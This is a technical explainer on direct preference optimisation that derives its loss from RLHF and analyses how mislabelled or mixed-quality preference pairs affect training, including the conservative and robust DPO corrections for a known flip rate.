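# Direct preference optimisation with noisy labels and noisy segment scores

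## How DPO learns from pairs of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, with the change measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to fit a model to people's preferences.

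Standard DPO's simplicity rests on the assumptions that every label is correct and that every part of a response should get the same weight. Neither is quite true of real data, since people mislabel pairs and a good response can contain a bad sentence. The easiest way to see both assumptions in the loss function is to derive it from RLHF.

### RLHF in three steps

In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a pre-trained language model on good example answers. They then sample two responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, ask people which is better, and fit a second network, the reward model, to these judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly under the reward model.

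Fitting the reward model takes a formula that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that people choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

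where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters: adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser), developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset.

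DPO makes the substantial assumption that a single reward lies behind all the labels. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give a counterexample with three raters and three responses. Each rater ranks the responses consistently, but two of the three prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first, a cycle that no assignment of rewards can reproduce.

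With a reward model in hand, the last step is to find the policy $\pi$ (the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the fine-tuned model from the first step. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and the constant beta sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to, and because a policy without it can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Because the policy samples discrete words, the gradient of the objective cannot be computed directly. Developers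 therefore use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly generates responses, scores them and updates the policy. PPO usually needs another network, a critic that estimates the expected reward partway through a response.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues observed that this last step has an exact solution on paper. Write the KL penalty out as an average, divide the objective by $-\beta$, and the maximisation becomes a minimisation of

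$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution, which tilts the reference model towards responses with high reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

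The solution is of little direct use, because the normalising constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size that Zeng and colleagues report for Llama 3, there are about $10^{510}$ responses of a hundred tokens. DPO gets round the sum by running the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

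The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for both responses of a pair, and it disappears from the difference. With $u^*(y)$ as shorthand for the other logarithm, that of $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, what remains is

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\,u^*(y_w)-\beta\,u^*(y_l).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs nothing more than this difference. Substitute it into the reward model's loss, put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and the result is the DPO loss:

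$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,[\log\sigma(m)],\qquad m=\beta\,u_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,u_\theta(y_l).$$

Here $u_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response $y$, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than under the reference model, and negative if less probable. The quantity $m$ is the margin, which is positive when the model's change from the reference agrees with the label. Computing the loss for one pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model.

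### The gradient and its weight

At the start of training the two models are identical, every margin is zero, and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$ on every pair. From there the model's parameters $\theta$ follow the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The bracketed terms raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales each pair's update. It is 0.5 at a margin of zero, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 0.95 at a margin of −3, so the update comes mostly from pairs that the model orders contrary to their labels. (The main text of the 2023 paper gives the factor correctly, but the appendix prints it with the sign reversed.) Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate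 when they removed this factor. The factor is a drawback when a label is wrong, because a mislabelled pair that the model orders sensibly has a negative margin and so gets a large update in the wrong direction.

How far should the model move on one pair? Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out the end point of perfect training. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, then

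$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose three in four raters prefer the chosen response. At a beta of 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the odds in favour of that response should grow by a factor of 9. At their default of 0.1, the factor is 59,049. A smaller beta thus lets the model move much further from the reference model. But most datasets record only one rater's choice per pair, or only the majority's, and standard DPO then treats the label as certain by setting $\alpha$ to 1. The margin then has no finite target, because the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows. Only early stopping and the competition between pairs for the same parameters keep the margins finite.

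### In what sense DPO is more stable

DPO is often called a stable alternative to RLHF, where "stable" refers to the training procedure. DPO trains in one supervised stage on a fixed dataset, without fitting a reward model, using a critic, or sampling from the model as it learns. An RLHF run with PPO depends on noisy estimates from freshly generated text. Rafailov and colleagues trace part of PPO's instability to a normalising term, because leaving that term out can give the policy gradient high variance. PPO implementations estimate the term with another network or a baseline, which can also be hard to get right, whereas the DPO loss needs neither.

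DPO also did well in its first experiments. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When human raters compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. These experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, with very little tuning of beta.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts DPO's lower training noise as an advantage but finds no theoretical guarantee that a lower loss brings a higher expected reward. Zeng and colleagues repeat a toy example in which a policy that minimises the loss may not earn a high reward. The reference model gives two of three possible responses a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero, and the only training pair marks the first response as better than the second. Any policy that gives the second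 response zero probability, and the first more than zero, minimises the DPO loss. One such policy puts 90% of its probability on the third response, about which the data contain no information. RLHF could never result in this policy, because its penalty for producing a response that the reference model rules out is infinite.

The loss can also be low while the model still ranks the two responses in the wrong order. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response about 20 times the probability of the chosen one (a difference of 3 in log-probability), and training narrows the gap to 2.7 times (a difference of 1). With beta at 0.5, the margin is 1 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, yet the model is still more likely to produce the rejected response. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse cases like this one and conclude that DPO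 matches RLHF only if the reference model is good enough. They grant that RLHF's optimum would also leave some of these pairs in the wrong order because of its penalty. Since the derivation doesn't require the chosen response to end up more probable, their result is better read as a limit on what a positive margin means than as an error in the algebra. The limit matters in practice, because when Chen and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data, they found that DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ordered wrongly by the point of lowest validation loss.

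Whether DPO or RLHF performs better depends on the conditions. The 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues reports that DPO uses less memory and is easier to implement, but is weak where the pairs cover few of the possible responses or differ from what the model itself generates. It cites an earlier comparison on Anthropic's data in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, likewise reports that PPO can outperform DPO when carefully tuned, but is still difficult to run stably. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that either method can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent the truth. It also constructs a case with a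 sparse true reward in which RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO.

Part of DPO's deficit comes from its fixed dataset, and developers can reduce that deficit by collecting new pairs from the model as it improves. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that this iterative form of DPO consistently beat the ordinary one in its experiments. The 2023 finding that DPO equals or beats PPO has not held up as a general rule, but DPO still takes less compute and is more stable to train.

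### Every token has the same coefficient

A language model generates a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so a response's log-ratio is a sum as well:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

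The margin is then

$$m=\beta\sum_{t\in y_w}\rho_t-\beta\sum_{t\in y_l}\rho_t.$$

*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) starts from this form of the loss to score responses sentence by sentence. Every token in the chosen response has the coefficient $+\beta$, and every token in the rejected response has $-\beta$. Grouping the tokens into segments, such as sentences, doesn't change the loss, because each segment contributes the sum of its tokens' terms multiplied by the same beta.

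One preference pair might have the prompt "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon, and who stayed in orbit?" The chosen response is "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. Buzz Aldrin stayed in orbit." The rejected response is "Some time in the seventies, I think." The label is right, since the chosen response is clearly better, but that response's second sentence is false because Michael Collins stayed in orbit. Here are two states the model might reach in training, with beta at 0.1.

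| | Log-ratio, true sentence | Log-ratio, false sentence | Log-ratio, rejected response | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | +1 | +3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| State B | +5 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

In state A the false sentence is about 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and in state B it is about a third as probable. State B is better, but the loss is the same for both. The gradient also weights every token of the chosen response by the same factor, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, so training on this pair pushes up the probability of the claim about Aldrin along with that of the date. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, name this uniform treatment as one of the major drawbacks of DPO.

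Although DPO gives every token in a response the same coefficient, it can change some tokens' probabilities more than others. The gradient of a token's log-probability varies from token to token, and is small where the model is already nearly certain. More importantly, a falsehood that appears in one chosen response may appear in many rejected ones, and those other pairs then lower its probability. *From r to Q* (2024) gives some evidence of this. It used a DPO-trained model to compute $\beta\rho_t$ for each token of a summary that had been altered to include a more senior job title and a higher salary. The values stood out at the tokens of the false statements and were similar elsewhere. This single qualitative example shows that DPO can learn which tokens matter from labels on whole responses, but not how reliably it does so. Reliability presumably depends on having enough pairs in which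 the response with the error is the rejected one.

### Two measures called "win rate"

Papers on DPO report their results as win rates, and the term covers two different measurements.

The judged win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Both models have to write responses, unless the opponent is a fixed text such as a human-written summary. The judge is a person or, more often, a strong language model. The 61% and 57% from 2023 are judged win rates. They depend on the opponent and on the judge's instructions. For the same comparison between DPO and PPO summaries, Rafailov and colleagues measured a 47% win rate for DPO when they asked GPT-4 only which summary was better, and 54% when they also asked which was more concise. Human raters put it at 58%. With the second prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of individual comparisons, about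 as often as people agreed with one another (65%).

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs on which the model's margin is positive. Measuring it requires no generated text, only four log-probabilities per pair to find the sign of the margin. A model with a positive margin on 118 of 200 pairs has a ranking accuracy of 59%, and guessing would give 50%. Shashidhar and colleagues describe a "win rate" of this kind in an appendix: the percentage of test prompts on which the model correctly tells the preferred response from the rejected one. Chen and colleagues call the share of positive margins "reward accuracy". They use "ranking accuracy" for a stricter test that leaves out the reference model and checks only whether the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one. The Apollo 11 model could have a positive margin and still give the rejected response a higher probability.

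Ranking accuracy is a poor stand-in for the judged win rate, though it is easy to compute and follows directly from what DPO optimises. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that the trained model may almost never write the held-out responses, and cites earlier evidence that the two measures correlate little. Chen and colleagues tracked both during a DPO run, using their stricter version of ranking accuracy and GPT-4 as the judge of 500 responses. The two rose together while the model was still close to the reference model. Later in the run, ranking accuracy kept rising but the judged win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still decreasing.

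## What wrong labels do to standard DPO

How much harm reversed labels do to DPO depends on how the errors arise, and researchers use several models of label noise.

### How labels go wrong

In the simplest model of label noise, each label is reversed independently with the same probability, the flip rate $\varepsilon$. This suits slips of attention, such as clicking the wrong button. Researchers can easily create this noise in an experiment by reversing a random 20% of a dataset's labels before training.

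Raters err more often when two responses are close in quality. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, represent this by supposing that a label favours $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)}{\omega}\right),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $\omega$ sets the amount of uncertainty. With $\omega$ at 1, the label goes to the worse response in 27% of pairs whose rewards differ by 1, and in 5% of pairs whose rewards differ by 3. With $\omega$ at 2, the figures are 38% and 18%. The formula with $\omega$ at 1 is the Bradley-Terry model, so DPO's derivation already allows for that many errors. A larger $\omega$ has the same effect on the labels as dividing every reward by $\omega$. Since DPO's ideal policy depends on the reward divided by beta, training on unlimited data of this kind amounts to using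 a beta $\omega$ times as large. The model then stays closer to the reference model, but it still learns the right order.

Errors that follow an irrelevant feature, such as length, are more dangerous. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, describe the observed labels as a mixture of the true preference $p^*$ and a biased one $p^b$:

$$p^{\mathrm{obs}}=(1-\lambda)\,p^*+\lambda\,p^b,$$

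where $\lambda$ is the share of labels that follow the bias. Suppose 30% of labels go to the longer response regardless of quality, while 60% of unbiased raters prefer the shorter one. The shorter response then wins only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the labels. The majority is wrong, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help.

Finally, raters often have to choose between responses that are equally good. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine and both responses only ask what the user has in mind. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assigns an inherently ambiguous pair a flip probability of 0.5. The right margin for a tie is zero, but a single forced label pushes the margin away from zero.

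### How many labels are wrong in real datasets

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on weighting individual tokens, reports that 20% to 40% of the labels in commonly used datasets contain errors. It cites *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which in turn cites *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) and several of that paper's sources. Gao and colleagues collected "noise rates" from earlier work, and most of them measure how often an AI judge or a reward model disagrees with human labels. The only figure for human raters, 19% to 37%, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

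That study had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbots' answers to 80 questions, and it measured how often two people gave the same verdict. It did not check their verdicts against a correct answer. They agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out, and 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third possible verdict. The 19% and the 37% are therefore rates of disagreement among people whom the study considered more skilled than crowd workers, though Gao and colleagues present them as the share of crowd workers' labels that are noisy.

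The rate at which two raters disagree overstates how often each is wrong, provided they make their mistakes independently. If each is wrong with probability $e$, they disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so 19% disagreement implies that each is wrong about 11% of the time. Wang and colleagues quote 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labellers, which implies an error rate of about 16% by the same calculation. The true rates could be higher, because raters who share a bias will agree even when both are wrong.

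Other estimates compare labels with a model's judgement. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and averaged their scores for each pair. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average favoured the rejected response, even though the models had trained on those labels. They also ranked held-out pairs by this average and asked GPT-4 to label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 highest-ranked pairs, 54% of those with an average near zero, and 16% of the 500 lowest-ranked. Reward models trained only on the bottom fifth of the training pairs did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels improved them. These results are better evidence of real error than disagreement between raters, although they rely heavily on GPT-4's judgement.

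For UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels based on GPT-4's scores, *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of 8,000 held-out labels. None of these figures is an audited error rate. Together they make an error rate between 10% and 25% more plausible than one between 20% and 40%, but it is quite uncertain how many of the disputed pairs have a right answer.

### The gradient weight of a reversed pair

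Once the model reaches a margin of 3 in the true direction, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ gives a correctly labelled pair a weight of 0.047 and a reversed pair, whose margin is −3, a weight of 0.953. At a flip rate of 10%, the reversed pairs contribute 0.1 × 0.953 = 0.095 to the average weight and the correct pairs contribute 0.9 × 0.047 = 0.043. The reversed pairs therefore have more than twice the total weight of the correct ones, even though they make up only a tenth of the data.

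Early in training the balance is very different:

| Margin in the true direction | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a reversed pair | Correct pairs' share (90% of data) | Reversed pairs' share (10% of data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.242 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.107 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.043 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.016 | 0.098 |

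The last two columns are equal at a margin of $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$. The average update widens the margin below that point and narrows it above. Zhu and colleagues derive the same threshold differently. They show that when labels flip at a fixed rate, their method of down-weighting suspicious material is guaranteed to help once the flip rate exceeds the average of $\sigma(-m)$. That average is 0.5 at the start of training, so the condition fails for any flip rate below one half. It holds only later, when the model already separates most of the correct pairs.

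### With unlimited data the ranking survives

There is a good argument that DPO is less fragile than the table suggests. When 10% of labels are wrong and the true preference is certain, the better response gets 90% of the labels, and a margin of 2.20 corresponds to a 90% preference probability. The large weights on reversed pairs bring the model to that margin and keep it there.

Liang and colleagues prove the general version. If a share $p^*$ of error-free labels would favour a response, and each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, DPO's ideal model assigns that response the preference probability

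$$p_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)\,p^*+\varepsilon\,(1-p^*)=p^*+(1-2p^*)\,\varepsilon.$$

A true preference of 0.95 with 20% flips becomes 0.77, and the ideal margin falls from $\log(0.95/0.05)=2.94$ to $\log(0.77/0.23)=1.21$. Liang and colleagues conclude from the change in probability that DPO is not noise-tolerant. Subtracting one half from both sides, however, gives

$$p_\varepsilon-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p^*-\tfrac12\right),$$

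so as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, the better response stays ahead.

Wrong labels make the model lose the difference between a strong preference and a very strong one. When 20% of labels are flipped, the ideal margin cannot exceed $\log 4=1.39$. A true preference of 0.99 has an ideal margin of 4.60 without noise and 1.35 with it, barely above the 1.21 for a preference of 0.95. The margin for a mild preference of 0.6 falls less, from 0.41 to 0.24.

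Wrong labels cause a further problem when a prompt has more than two responses. Margins derived from a reward must add up, so if A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 4. After 20% flips, the ideal margins are 0.99 for A over B, 0.99 for B over C and 1.32 for A over C. No set of rewards can satisfy all three, because the first two add up to 1.98. The margins DPO learns are then a compromise that depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

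### How much data it takes to average out the errors

The argument from unlimited data relies on each pair having many labels, most of them correct. Datasets usually have only one label per pair, so if that label is reversed, only labels on other pairs that the model represents similarly can offset the error.

Im and Li analyse when such cancelling works. In their simplified setting, each response is a single token, and the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere. One token is the better answer in the first cluster, and the other token is better in the second. Early in training, the boundary the model learns depends on the difference between the labelled averages of the clusters. Independent flips multiply this difference by $1-2\varepsilon$, which shrinks it without changing its direction. The random error in the difference falls as the number of pairs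 grows.

Their theorem bounds the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly. For $N$ training pairs, representations of dimension $d$ and clusters of tightness $\gamma$, this share is at most

$$c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right),\qquad\text{provided that}\qquad \varepsilon\le\frac12-O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The clusters must also be far enough apart. The flip rate does not appear in the bound itself, so noise below the threshold costs almost nothing. For loose clusters the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$. Moving from 10% flips to 40% therefore takes about 16 times as much data. At 50% the labels contain no information and the model guesses.

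Im and Li tested this with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, using short statements that express a given trait and raising the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of five percentage points. The model kept its accuracy up to higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". This fits the theory, because the average representations of agreeing and disagreeing statements were 18.3 apart for the first trait and 5.1 apart for the second. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated agreeing from disagreeing statements more widely for both traits and was more robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less widely and was less robust.

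These results are reassuring, but they concern ranking accuracy in an easy classification task. The theorem also covers only the early part of training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Im and Li expect the theorem to hold when the flip probability varies from pair to pair, with the average rate in place of $\varepsilon$. This expectation is reasonable if the variation is unrelated to the representations. If longer responses are mislabelled more often, the errors tilt the boundary as well as shrinking the difference, and more data will not correct the tilt.

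### Memorisation and biased errors

A model that trains for long enough can fit reversed labels one by one instead of averaging over them. Liang and colleagues found signs of this when they trained Llama-2-7B to summarise Reddit posts. With no added reversals, a second pass through the data raised DPO's judged win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. With 20% of labels reversed, the rate was 42.4% after one pass and 39.2% after three. Mistral-7B fell further under the same noise, from 56.8% to 48.6%. The losses on reversed and correct pairs also became more alike during training, as expected if the model was memorising the reversed labels. Stopping early is therefore a partial defence, though it also limits what the model learns from the correct pairs.

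Unlike memorisation, which comes from too much training on too little data, biased errors remain a problem however much data there is. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ran a simulation with skewed features and concentrated the label flips along a feature unrelated to the true preference. The flips pulled the direction DPO learned away from the true one. Evidence from language models is more limited. Afzali and colleagues added labels that favoured longer responses to UltraFeedback and trained Llama-2-7B. When the biased share increased from 30% to 50%, the average length of DPO's answers rose from 407 to 418 tokens, and its judged win rate fell from 36.2% to 35.5%. With only 150 test prompts, both changes are too small to be strong evidence of an effect.

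### Experiments with deliberate errors

Gao and colleagues ran the first widely cited experiments on how DPO's performance falls as the flip rate rises. They trained T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters and is tiny by today's standards, on summarisation and dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" preferences. The researchers corrupted these in three ways: flipping labels at random, flipping them more often when the two responses had similar rewards, and adding random errors to the rewards before choosing the better response. They then used the same reward model to compare the trained model's responses with those of the model before DPO training.

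Raising the flip rate by ten points lowered the judged win rate by less than ten points when the flip rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the flip rate was above 40%. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, with a win rate above 50%, and did harm only when the labels were completely random. Raising beta to strengthen the KL penalty did not generally reduce the damage. Liang and colleagues later cited the finding as a 30% fall in performance for a 10% rise in noise, without mentioning that this applies only when nearly half the labels are already wrong.

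The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at the same flip rate, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the harm depends on the rate of noise, not the type. But none of the three favours an irrelevant feature, so the conclusion does not extend to errors like a preference for longer responses. It has held up for noise without such a bias. On Anthropic's dialogue data with 40% noise, Zhu and colleagues measured a judged win rate for DPO of 53.4% when flips were random and 53.5% when close pairs were more likely to be flipped.

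Tests on larger models confirm that DPO gets worse as flips increase, but the cost varies greatly with the task. Liang and colleagues reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets and had GPT-4 judge the results. The opponent was an older OpenAI model for the two dialogue datasets and the dataset's own preferred summary for the third. DPO's judged win rates were:

| Model and dataset | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
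|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

Reversing 40% of the labels lowered scores by 4 points in the mildest case and almost 22 in the worst. Both models' scores fell most on summaries. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarisation is more sensitive to noise because it is a more objective task than dialogue. In four of the six rows, flipping the first 20% of labels lowered the score more than flipping the next 20%, so the accelerating decline that Gao and colleagues saw does not always occur in this range. The 90.6% is the published score of a model that another team trained,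 so the first fall in that row may partly reflect differences in training.

Zhu and colleagues found a more gradual decline on Anthropic's data, with judged win rates of 59.3%, 56.8% and 53.4% when 20%, 30% and 40% of labels were flipped. The share of responses that a separate model rated safe fell from 45% to 38%.

The flip rates in such experiments understate the total noise, because the datasets already contain errors. If 25% of the labels are wrong before any flipping, reversing a random 20% leaves 0.25 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 35% wrong, since some flips correct existing errors. The "clean" baseline is then a model trained with 25% noise, and the measured decline excludes whatever harm those original errors did.

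### Several criteria in one label

Labels can mislead even when raters make no mistakes. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues this for image generators, whose output people judge on beauty, fidelity of detail and match with the prompt. Existing datasets record one overall verdict per pair. If the winning image is more beautiful but matches the prompt less well, training moves the model towards beauty and away from matching the prompt. A pair decided the other way has the opposite effect. The paper shows theoretically that combining several criteria into one label produces these conflicting gradients.

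Their remedy, Semi-DPO, first trains on the pairs that a committee of reward models agrees on. It treats the conflicting pairs as unlabelled and uses the trained model to relabel them. Liu and colleagues found that a larger committee gave a cleaner starting set and a better final model.

Whether the original labels count as noisy depends on what developers want from them. If every rater weighs beauty and accuracy in the same way, a single reward can represent the weighted sum, and the label is correct for the whole image. Problems arise when raters use different weights, or when developers want the model to improve on each criterion separately. Semi-DPO's experiments involve only images, but text has the same problem. In the Apollo 11 pair, training on the correct label also rewards the false sentence about Aldrin.

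## Conservative DPO and rDPO: correcting for a known flip rate

When labels flip at random and at a known rate, developers can correct the DPO loss without knowing which labels are wrong. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) both do this with a single flip rate $\varepsilon$ for all pairs. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed cDPO in a 2023 note. It treats every label as slightly uncertain. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced rDPO, whose loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct labels.

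### Conservative DPO

Write $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss on a pair with margin $m$. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the sign of the margin, so the same pair with the opposite label has the loss $\ell(-m)$. Conservative DPO takes a weighted average of the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

Conservative DPO uses label smoothing, a common technique in classification. At a flip rate of 20%, it trains the model towards an 80% preference for the chosen response instead of 100%.

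Because $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m)=e^m$, the swapped loss $\ell(-m)$ equals $\ell(m)+m$, and the cDPO loss simplifies to $\ell(m)+\varepsilon m$. The added term penalises large margins. It also lowers the gradient weight from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$, which is zero at

$$m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a pair with one label, the conservative DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20 if the flip rate is 10%, 1.39 if it is 20% and 0.41 if it is 40%. Above that margin the gradient weight is negative and training lowers the margin, whereas standard DPO keeps raising it without limit. Smoothing limits the damage from a flipped label, but the model still learns the wrong order, only less confidently. At a flip rate of 20%, the best margin for a flipped pair is −1.39, measured in favour of the response that is actually better.

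With plenty of data, smoothing does some harm. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, show that if a share $p$ of labels favours a response, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives that response a preference probability of $p+\varepsilon-2p\varepsilon$. Random flips change the labels by the same formula, so cDPO shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk. If the true preference is certain and 20% of labels flip, DPO's ideal margin is 1.39 and cDPO's is 0.75. At 40% flips, the margins are 0.41 and 0.08, so cDPO barely separates the two responses.

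Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as an approximation to the loss that follows directly from the flip model,

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

The cDPO loss is an upper bound on this expression. They set the exact version aside because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. This is not a strong objection, since the exact version still has its minimum at the true preference with unlimited data. The exact version also gives little weight to labels that the model confidently contradicts. At a margin of −3 and a flip rate of 20%, its gradient weight is 0.12, compared with 0.75 for cDPO and 0.95 for DPO.

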